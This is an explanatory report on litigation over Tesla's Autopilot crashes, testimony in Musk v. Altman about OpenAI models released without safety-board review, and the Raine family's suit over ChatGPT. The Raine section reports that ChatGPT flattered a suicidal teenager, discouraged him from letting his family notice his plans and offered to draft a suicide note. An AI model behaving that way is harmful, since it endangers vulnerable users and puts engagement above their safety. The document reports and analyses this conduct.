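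Tesla then conceded that its servers had held the snapshot since the start of the case. It said that it had searched diligently and made its statements sincerely, and that the failure was a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its trial lawyer, Joel Smith, called its handling of the data "clumsy" and the result of a "ridiculous perfect storm". He also argued that the data helped Tesla's defence, so the company had no reason to hide it.

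The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had steered the police away from the snapshot, deleted it from its servers and later tried to overwrite the remaining copy. They asked Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. In April 2025 she refused. She was "not persuaded" that Tesla had wilfully withheld information or deliberately tried to destroy evidence, but found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce it. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs.

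Bloom's decision is the best available account of Tesla's intent, but it does not rule out deliberate concealment. She said the plaintiffs had to meet an exceptionally high burden, and they had already obtained the data three months before trial. Thadani and Siddiqui also reported testimony from an Autopilot engineer and manager that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. That testimony is evidence that somebody deleted a file, but not of who did it or why.

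A later Electrek article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, said that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. This seems to refer to a different lawsuit. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reported that a Florida state judge, not Bloom, sanctioned Tesla that month for repeatedly failing to produce vehicle-testing documents in another fatal crash case.

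Both sides used the recovered data at trial. The augmented video showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away, less than two seconds at 62 mph, and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while its planned path ran straight through the Tahoe. Smith argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time, and McGee acknowledged that he had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, away. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him.

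The plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's statement only because a second copy of the data survived outside the company's control. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works on such crashes, warned that insurers may sell a wrecked car for parts before anyone examines it, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Greentheonly said Tesla had since restricted access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. A plaintiff who sues a frontier lab over an internal test may have no second copy to find, because the logs may exist only on the lab's servers.

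### Testimony about the 2016 video

The family of Walter Huang, who died in the 2018 Mountain View crash, obtained the best-known testimony about Tesla's marketing. In October 2016, Tesla had published a video of a Model X driving through city streets and parking itself. It opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself.

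Ashok Elluswamy, who was in charge of Autopilot software, testified in a 2022 deposition in *Huang v. Tesla* that Tesla's 2016 self-driving video was meant to show what the company could build into the system, not what customers' cars could do at the time. The car in the video had followed a predetermined route using three-dimensional maps, which customers' cars did not use. It also stopped for red lights, which customers' cars could not then do. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself.

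Elluswamy's account is credible because he was a senior manager who had worked on the demonstration and was testifying against his employer's interest. It shows that people at Tesla knew the video would give viewers a false impression of the product, but not that they expected anyone to crash because of it. In internal emails obtained by Bloomberg, Musk told the team he would present the demonstration as something the car would be able to do in the future, but the opening text he had dictated was in the present tense.

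The Huang case also produced evidence that executives knew drivers were using Autopilot carelessly. In a 2016 email to the head of the Autopilot programme, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, wrote that he had missed exits while using Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails or calls, and that he knew Tesla did not recommend using it this way. The email, sent two years before Huang's death, was an early warning that even people who knew the rules would stop paying attention, though one executive's admission cannot show how common the problem was.

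Musk's testimony was harder to get. Lawyers for Huang's family wanted to ask him about his public statements on Autopilot's abilities. Tesla replied that he could not recall the details and that, because he was famous, some recordings of him might be deepfakes. In 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the deepfake argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered a limited deposition. Tesla settled with the family in April 2024, just before the trial, and asked the court to keep the amount secret. No jury decided whether the video or the executives' knowledge had anything to do with Huang's death.

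The testimony about the video became useful in the Key Largo case, where Bloom included in the undisputed facts that Tesla had staged parts of the video and that a car had crashed during filming. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video. He recalled probably watching videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel, but he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car.

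Another document from discovery supports both sides. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany about possible confusion over Autopilot, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. Most people understood the limits, but Tesla had put Autopilot in a great many cars, and it now had its own evidence that a minority of drivers might trust the system completely.

### What Tesla knew and whether it could be punished

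*Banner v. Tesla* tested whether this kind of internal knowledge was enough for punitive damages. Jeremy Banner, the driver, died in the Delray Beach crash almost three years after the very similar one in Williston. In depositions taken in 2021, Tesla engineers testified that the company had not changed Autopilot between the two crashes to handle crossing traffic. One of them, Chris Payne, said Tesla knew cars might encounter such traffic but had not designed Autopilot to detect it.

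Florida requires plaintiffs to show a judge a reasonable basis in the evidence before they can add a claim for punitive damages. In November 2023, Judge Reid Scott of the Palm Beach County circuit court allowed Banner's family to add one. He concluded that a jury could reasonably find that Tesla, through Musk and its engineers, was "acutely aware" of the problem with crossing traffic and still let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. He also criticised the 2016 video for giving no indication that it was aspirational.

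A state appeals court reversed his decision in February 2025. Florida's Supreme Court had required a disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter" before courts could punish a carmaker over a product's design. The appeals court thought the family's evidence fell far short of that, because Autopilot met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers to stay attentive.

The appeals court had a point that knowing about a product's limitation should not be enough to punish its maker. Engineers always know of things their product cannot do, and a company that studied its product's weaknesses carefully would otherwise be easier to punish than one that never looked. Tesla's manual also told owners where to use Autosteer. The plaintiffs' best reply is that Tesla also knew that people were using Autopilot where the manual told them not to, that somebody had already died that way, and that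 its software could identify the type of road.

Relying on industry standards is more questionable when a technology is new. The standards may be weak because few companies have built the product, and the leading company can influence what counts as normal. But a carmaker that meets existing standards can fairly complain if a jury later punishes it for missing one that nobody had written. *Banner* decided only whether a jury could also punish Tesla, not whether the company should compensate the family.

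### The verdict of 1 August 2025

Four months after *Banner*, Bloom still let the Key Largo plaintiffs ask for punitive damages. She dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but ruled that a reasonable jury could find Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit, as Fortune (2025) reported. In making this ruling, she had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour.

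Tesla could have avoided the trial by accepting the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, but it refused. Angulo and Neima Benavides, the victim's sister, said they had rejected a confidential settlement offer from Tesla because they wanted the public to know what had happened.

After a three-week trial and less than a day of deliberation, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.5 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

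The jury heard three main criticisms of the car's design: Tesla had not blocked Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road, had not monitored drivers with a camera, and had not made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* interprets the verdict as support for the first two criticisms. That is plausible, but Tesla later complained that nobody could tell which theory the jury had accepted. The verdict shows that the jury held Tesla partly responsible for this crash, but it is hard to draw a more precise engineering lesson from it.

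The punitive award is also not a finding that Tesla covered up evidence. According to Tesla, Bloom ruled at the end of the trial that the jury could not base punitive damages on the missing data or on Musk's statements. She still let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects, and Tesla says she refused its request for a corrective jury instruction. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was guessing at the jurors' reasons, but if she was right, they punished Tesla for something Bloom had ruled out as a basis for punitive damages.

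### Tesla's challenge and the appeal

On 29 August, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash by speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented it. It also said the plaintiffs' experts were speculating, because they had not identified a comparable car with all the features they wanted.

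Much of the motion argued that the jury should not have heard evidence about the missing data, Musk's predictions about future cars, and other Autopilot crashes that Tesla considered too different. Bloom had told jurors to treat the other crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew. The complaint about Musk has some merit. Bloom had written that, two days before the crash, Musk claimed Autopilot did not need driver monitoring. But in the remarks she quoted, he expected Tesla to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least six more months and predicted that monitoring would later become unnecessary.

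Tesla argued that *Banner* was binding on punitive damages because the evidence was practically the same. The cases do have much in common, including the engineers' failure to restrict which roads Autopilot could be used on. But better attention monitoring could hardly have helped Banner, who had only just switched Autopilot on, whereas Tesla had recorded McGee misusing the system repeatedly. Whether that makes Tesla's conduct equivalent to manslaughter is a much harder question than whether Tesla should have locked him out for longer.

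As a fallback, Tesla asked the court to reduce the damages. Florida law generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla wanted the court to count only its own share of the compensatory damages. It also argued that the US Constitution barred a punitive award larger than the compensatory one, and that the compensatory award was excessive. The jury had given Angulo $70 million, although his lawyers had asked for $54 million. Before the trial, the two sides had agreed to limit the damages, but they disagreed about what the agreement meant. Tesla's reading would reduce the total to $172 million, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

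Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

In July 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) jointly with insurers and technology companies' representatives. They warned that the verdict would discourage safety features, since a company held liable because its driver assistance should have done more may decide to offer none. They added that a car programmed to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for no reason, and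 the car behind could hit it.

That is a serious objection to the plaintiffs' criticism of the braking system. It is a weaker objection to locking out a driver with 23 strikeouts for longer, because that would not have required new sensors or made the car brake unexpectedly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026. The jury's findings stand for now, but the appeals court could reduce the award, order a new trial or rule for Tesla.

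### Why a Riverside jury sided with Tesla

Tesla won both Autopilot cases that reached a jury before *Benavides*. The second concerned Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 mph in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were seriously hurt. On 31 October 2023, a jury in Riverside County, California, found by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

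The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the road. The main internal Tesla document they relied on was a 2017 safety analysis that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a possible problem. Tesla replied that engineers write such analyses to find hazards before they happen, and that it had then built a safeguard to stop Autopilot from turning the wheel so sharply. It also argued that Lee had been drinking, though his blood alcohol was below the legal limit, and that nobody had established whether Autopilot was on.

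Tesla's explanation of the document was reasonable. A company that takes safety seriously will document many things that could go wrong, and a plaintiff can make almost any of those documents sound like an admission. To connect the 2017 analysis to Lee's death, his lawyers needed evidence that the same fault had occurred in his car that night, and the jury evidently did not think they had it.

The two juries decided largely different questions on different evidence. In Riverside, the plaintiffs had to show that the car had malfunctioned. In Key Largo, Bloom had dismissed the manufacturing claim before trial, and the plaintiffs could accept that Autopilot had worked as Tesla designed it and argue that the design was unsafe. Tesla's records on driver attention, unsuitable roads and earlier crashes were therefore far more relevant in Key Largo. Both sides there also agreed that Autopilot was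 at least partly on, and the recovered snapshot showed what it had detected.

The Miami jury also heard much more about Tesla's public claims than the Riverside jury had. The Riverside judge had excluded some of Musk's statements about Autopilot before trial. In Miami, Judge Bloom admitted many of them because they could help jurors decide what an ordinary buyer would expect from the car.

The outcome may also have depended on the fact that Benavides Leon and Angulo had never agreed to use Autopilot or read a warning about it. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, said in a webinar reported by Insurance Journal that this might explain much of the size of the verdict. It also mattered legally that neither victim was driving. Marquette University Law School noted that in most states a driver who is 67 percent at fault cannot recover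 anything from the manufacturer. But this cannot fully explain why the cases ended differently, since Lee's passengers were not driving either and they lost.

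## Sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety reviews in Musk's lawsuit

When *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, former OpenAI executives, directors and staff testified under oath about how the company decided whether to release its models. Elon Musk had accused OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case did not involve a death or injury, unlike the lawsuits that allowed people to demand Tesla's safety records.

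### Why a case about a charity reached safety reviews

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the next year, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. Musk sued in 2024, after founding a competing for-profit company, xAI. He alleged that Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman, the president, had unjustly enriched themselves and breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donations for the purpose donors intended. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. All the defendants denied the claims.

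Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI's founding charter required it to prioritise AI safety and that its leaders had failed to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Molo also told jurors that the defendants could not win if the jury did not believe Altman. If Altman had said something false about a safety review, that would support both arguments.

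Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers narrowly limited testimony about safety. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she told the lawyers on the fourth day, Piedmont Exedra reported. She barred one of Musk's experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from discussing catastrophe or human extinction. She also excluded safety details of specific products, according to Lopatto's live coverage (2026). As a result, the jury heard very little about what the reviews had found, though it heard a good deal about who had told whom that a model needed no review.

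### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

The testimony concerned reviews by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that was meant to examine risky models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021, when no law required them to. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold had to go to the board before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through tests in which people deliberately tried to make it misbehave. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product.

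This is a company's own account, and it leaves out who could decide that a model did not need a review. Both incidents discussed at the trial concerned that decision.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from late 2021 to November 2023, said in a video deposition that the Deployment Safety Board's procedures had become "less slapdash" over time, but that she still worried about its "fragility", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. She also said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", Lopatto reported. Without an established science of testing, a review depends heavily on the judgement of the people who carry it out, so it matters a lot whether they see the model at all.

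### The GPT-4 test in India

Toner testified that she had learned Microsoft released a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Other sources place this release in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft was publicly testing a chatbot for its Bing search engine there in November 2022. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023.

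The incident had been in dispute for years. In 2023 Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that some colleagues believed the Indian version contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get approval first. He said the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to the NZ Herald's version of the article.

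In April 2026, a few weeks before the trial, The New Yorker reported that an OpenAI employee had taken a director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, according to the passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its position and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*.

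It therefore seems safe to accept that GPT-4 reached members of the public before the required review. Toner said so under oath, Kokotajlo had said much the same two years earlier, and Microsoft abandoned its denial. It is harder to say who was responsible. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, OpenAI's staff had given sensible advice, but the joint board had no reliable way to make one of its two members follow the rules.

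The test seems to have led to little beyond some odd conversations, so it matters mostly for what happened to the procedure. Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board did nothing afterwards is more serious but less certain, since he heard much of what he described from colleagues. It is also somewhat unclear which body should have done the review. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed GPT-4, but Shaw said in 2024 that "a predecessor" had approved the first release.

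### What Altman said the lawyers had decided

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described the second incident in a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

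The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Press reports of Murati's testimony do not name the model, but Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the safety board's review and that Altman told the company's directors it did not need one. Molo made the same allegation. If the model was GPT-4 Turbo, Altman spoke to Murati in 2023, before the release.

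It is unclear whether anyone eventually reviewed the model. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* says Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and afterwards made sure the model went through the board. That contradicts Toner's account. TokenFeed is a weak source, but Murati was much closer to the release than Toner, who as an outside director might not have heard about a late review. Murati and Toner could also have been talking about different models. The documents that staff were supposed to prepare for every review would show whether this one took place.

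Altman's intent is also uncertain. Murati could testify to what he told her and that it was wrong, but he may have misunderstood a lawyer or taken a vague answer as permission. His intent matters less for judging the review process than for judging him. Whether or not he meant to mislead her, a senior executive could exempt a model from review by reporting a legal opinion that nobody had written down, and if TokenFeed is right, the review took place only because Murati decided to check.

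Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His opinion is reasonable, but it depends on facts that Molo still had to prove.

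### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for keeping the company to its mission and could dismiss Altman, the chief executive, but it relied on him for much of its information. Toner testified that Altman did not give the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

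In her deposition, McCauley went beyond safety and described lies, resistance to oversight and a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was its chief scientist at the time, testified that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year and spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he thought Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI. On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and a fourth director removed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Sutskever changed sides, and Altman returned within days. Toner and McCauley then left the board.

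These accounts agree, but three of the four witnesses had made the decision together and had reason to justify it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sutskever's evidence is the strongest because he had regretted the dismissal and had a great deal to lose by damaging OpenAI, where he valued his stake at about $7 billion.

### The teams that OpenAI disbanded

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, described in her testimony a slow erosion of OpenAI's safety teams after Altman's return, according to a news report reposted by SarkariForms. She had worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at practically any intellectual task. In late 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving the team. The company offered its members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her continue the work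 she cared about, and she left. Campbell said it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done".

Reporting from the time supports Campbell's testimony. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, had announced its closure and said its staff would go to other teams. Campbell also testified about the end of the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. OpenAI had dissolved that team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

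The computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team is better evidence of its commitment to safety than the team's disbanding, because the same people could do safety work elsewhere in the company. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that the real figure was between 1 and 2 percent. Their account was not trial testimony, and OpenAI disputes a related claim that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. But the promise was specific, and anyone with the company's usage logs could check whether OpenAI kept it.

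### OpenAI's answer

Altman testified on 12 May that he "was not trying to deceive the board", and he attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings". He said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that he also argued a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. The need for that money does not explain why a model would be exempt from a review that the company had already set up.

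Murati's testimony also gives some support to Altman's side. She said her concern was that he told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", Khaleej Times reported. (One Bloomberg report has her saying this of Musk, which looks like a slip.) But she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him. Murati made the most specific allegation about a safety review, yet she seems to have seen the problem mainly as bad management. Bad management is hard to separate from a safety problem, though, when a review process depends on executives telling one another accurately what the lawyers have decided.

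OpenAI's lawyers focused much of their effort on Musk's own record on safety. Joshua Achiam, now the company's "chief futurist", described a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving the board. Musk wanted to develop AGI faster, and Achiam told him that a race would be unsafe. "He snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam testified, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", which the judge did not admit into evidence. Achiam said OpenAI was deeply committed to safety, but conceded under cross-examination that his equity in the company was worth more than $10 million.

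Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. The judge allowed limited questions on the subject because Musk had contrasted for-profit and nonprofit motives. Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that this risk applies to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what he knew about its "safety card", an informal name for a developer's report on a model's safety tests, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that xAI publishes such reports too. Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called, said xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's.

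This evidence was useful for judging Musk's motives, but it has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped a review in India or whether Altman misreported a legal opinion. It also shows little about xAI's practices, since Campbell had never worked there and Musk gave hardly any details.

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, because the three-year time limit on his claims had run out before he filed in 2024. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted its finding the same day and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

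Because both main claims were filed too late, the jurors did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should bar him from winning, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

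No judge or jury has therefore decided whether anyone bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman misled Murati or the directors. A verdict for Musk might not have settled these questions either, because the jury could have found a breach of trust based on the Microsoft deals alone, without believing any of the testimony about safety reviews. Nor can OpenAI fairly cite its win as a finding that its reviews were sound.

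That leaves readers to weigh the witnesses for themselves. Nearly all of them had an interest in the outcome or a history with one of the parties:

| Witness | Role at OpenAI | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Chief technology officer until 2024 | Now runs another AI company |
| Toner and McCauley | Directors until November 2023 | Voted to remove Altman |
| Sutskever | Co-founder and director | Voted to remove Altman, then to bring him back |
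| Zilis | Director from 2020 to 2023 | Works for Musk and has four children with him |
| Campbell | Safety researcher until 2024 | Left because she disagreed with the company's direction |
| Altman | Chief executive | Defendant |
| Achiam | Employee since 2017 | Holds equity worth more than $10 million |

### How far testimony about 2023 applies to 2026

The critics who testified had all left OpenAI by the end of 2024, and the two incidents they described date from 2022 and 2023. Toner said the Deployment Safety Board improved while she was a director. Her remark about its fragility is harder to rely on, because she no longer had an inside view by the time of her deposition. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to change. OpenAI may since have closed the gaps, for instance by requiring written approval for every exemption, but the trial produced little evidence either way.

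The risks have also changed. The board's job was to review models before release, which made sense when the main worry was what a chatbot would tell its users. But the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 did their damage during internal testing, so even a perfect check just before release could have come too late.

The testimony is still relevant, though, because Altman runs the company and the directors who complained that he kept them uninformed are gone. OpenAI also closed both of its long-term safety teams after the events of 2023, which a company that took the directors' complaints seriously would be unlikely to do. The testimony is good evidence that in 2022 and 2023 OpenAI could release a model without the safety board's review, or come close to doing so. It also suggests that OpenAI's directors could not count on Altman for a full and accurate account when that happened.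 Someone with the power to demand the safety board's files could check whether this could still happen by comparing the models OpenAI has released since then with those the board reviewed.

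## Lawsuits over harm from chatbots and what they have brought to light

Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* described how OpenAI decided whether to release a model. Lawsuits by families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death concern its effects on people after release. These families often start with better evidence, because the app normally stores conversations word for word. Matthew and Maria Raine found months of their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT after he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. That August they sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco court.

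### What Adam Raine's conversations show

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* quotes many of its replies. When Adam said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything. He later wrote that he wanted to leave something where his family would notice it, so that someone would try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. Five days before he died, it offered to draft a suicide note.

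Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, Fortune (2025) reported. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

OpenAI disputes the family's interpretation of the conversations more than their content. In its formal answer of November 2025, it said that the family had quoted selectively and that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. That may well be true, but it doesn't refute the quoted replies, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still discourage a boy from letting his family notice. OpenAI gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot judge how typical the quotations are.

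A chat log is better evidence of what a product did than almost anything available after a car crash, because investigators don't have to recover the product's behaviour from damaged hardware or rely on a witness's memory. But the log contains very little about why the company built the product that way. It leaves out the training data, the company's instructions to the model and any arguments among staff about either. A flattering reply, for example, could result from a plan to keep people chatting or from a training mistake that nobody noticed.

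OpenAI's own accounts suggest that it made mistakes. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Three months earlier, it had explained why an update to GPT-4o, the model Adam used, made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Some expert testers felt that the updated model behaved slightly oddly, but the company released it because users in trials liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The update came out two weeks after Adam's death, so it could not have affected him. Still, OpenAI's explanation shows how it weighed a vague safety concern against popularity, which nobody could learn from chat logs.

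Fortune also reported that OpenAI's systems found 377 messages that met its definition of self-harm content. OpenAI therefore had software that could recognise such messages, but the count does not show whether the software could trigger any response or whether an employee saw the results. The Raines need OpenAI's internal records to find out whether the results went largely unchecked, as Uber's recordings of its test drivers did.

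### The rules OpenAI changed

The Raines' amended complaint of October 2025 accuses OpenAI of twice weakening its rules on self-harm to keep people talking. OpenAI published the rules, so their wording is not in doubt. TIME quotes the first two versions, and *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the plaintiffs' case, covers all three.

| Date | OpenAI's published wording | The family's interpretation |
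|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" | A clear refusal that protected users |
| May 2024 | "should not change or quit the conversation"; "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Contradictory instructions that put engagement first |
| February 2025 | "take extra care in risky situations" | A weaker rule, because self-harm was no longer "disallowed content" |

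The family's reading of the May 2024 change is too harsh. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, so OpenAI could have had a good reason to drop it. The new passage also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources, which the plaintiffs' summary omits. The two instructions don't strictly contradict each other, since volunteers on crisis lines follow both. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, has a stronger point when he says that such rules cause problems for a computer. A model has to balance the two instructions for months, with a user who may be getting worse.

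The published rules also don't show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed, because they describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI still has to train a model to follow them. When OpenAI published the May 2024 version, it said it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from guidelines it had used in training. The Raines, however, treat the publication dates as the dates on which OpenAI reprogrammed the product.

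They support this with figures on Adam's use. In January 2025 he had a few dozen chats a day, 1.6 percent of which contained self-harm language. By April he had about 300 a day, and 17 percent contained it. The increase is alarming, but it is weak evidence that the February change caused it, because a teenager in a deepening crisis would probably have talked about self-harm more anyway. Training records and internal comparisons of model versions would be much better evidence. OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics of the amended complaint and said it continuously refined its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*.

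### The allegation of shortened testing

In their original complaint, the Raines alleged that Altman had moved up GPT-4o's release to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their lawyers told TIME that OpenAI had spent a week on testing instead of months.

The suit's claim about the week of testing has some independent support. In July 2024, more than a year before the suit, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week and that employees had felt pressure to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. However, the article was about tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons. Even a month of those tests would probably not have shown how GPT-4o responded to a suicidal teenager over thousands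 of messages.

The amended complaint also accuses employees of overriding recommendations to delay the launch. It lists them as "John Doe Employees 1-10" because the family did not know their names. The Raines made most of their claims about OpenAI's internal conduct "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand. Plaintiffs can hardly avoid this before discovery, but it means the complaint is not evidence that anyone recommended a delay.

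The most useful records would be the test plan for GPT-4o, any requests for more time, and the document approving its launch. None of these records, nor any sworn testimony about the tests, appears to have become public in the Raine case by December 2026.

### OpenAI's defence and the state of the cases

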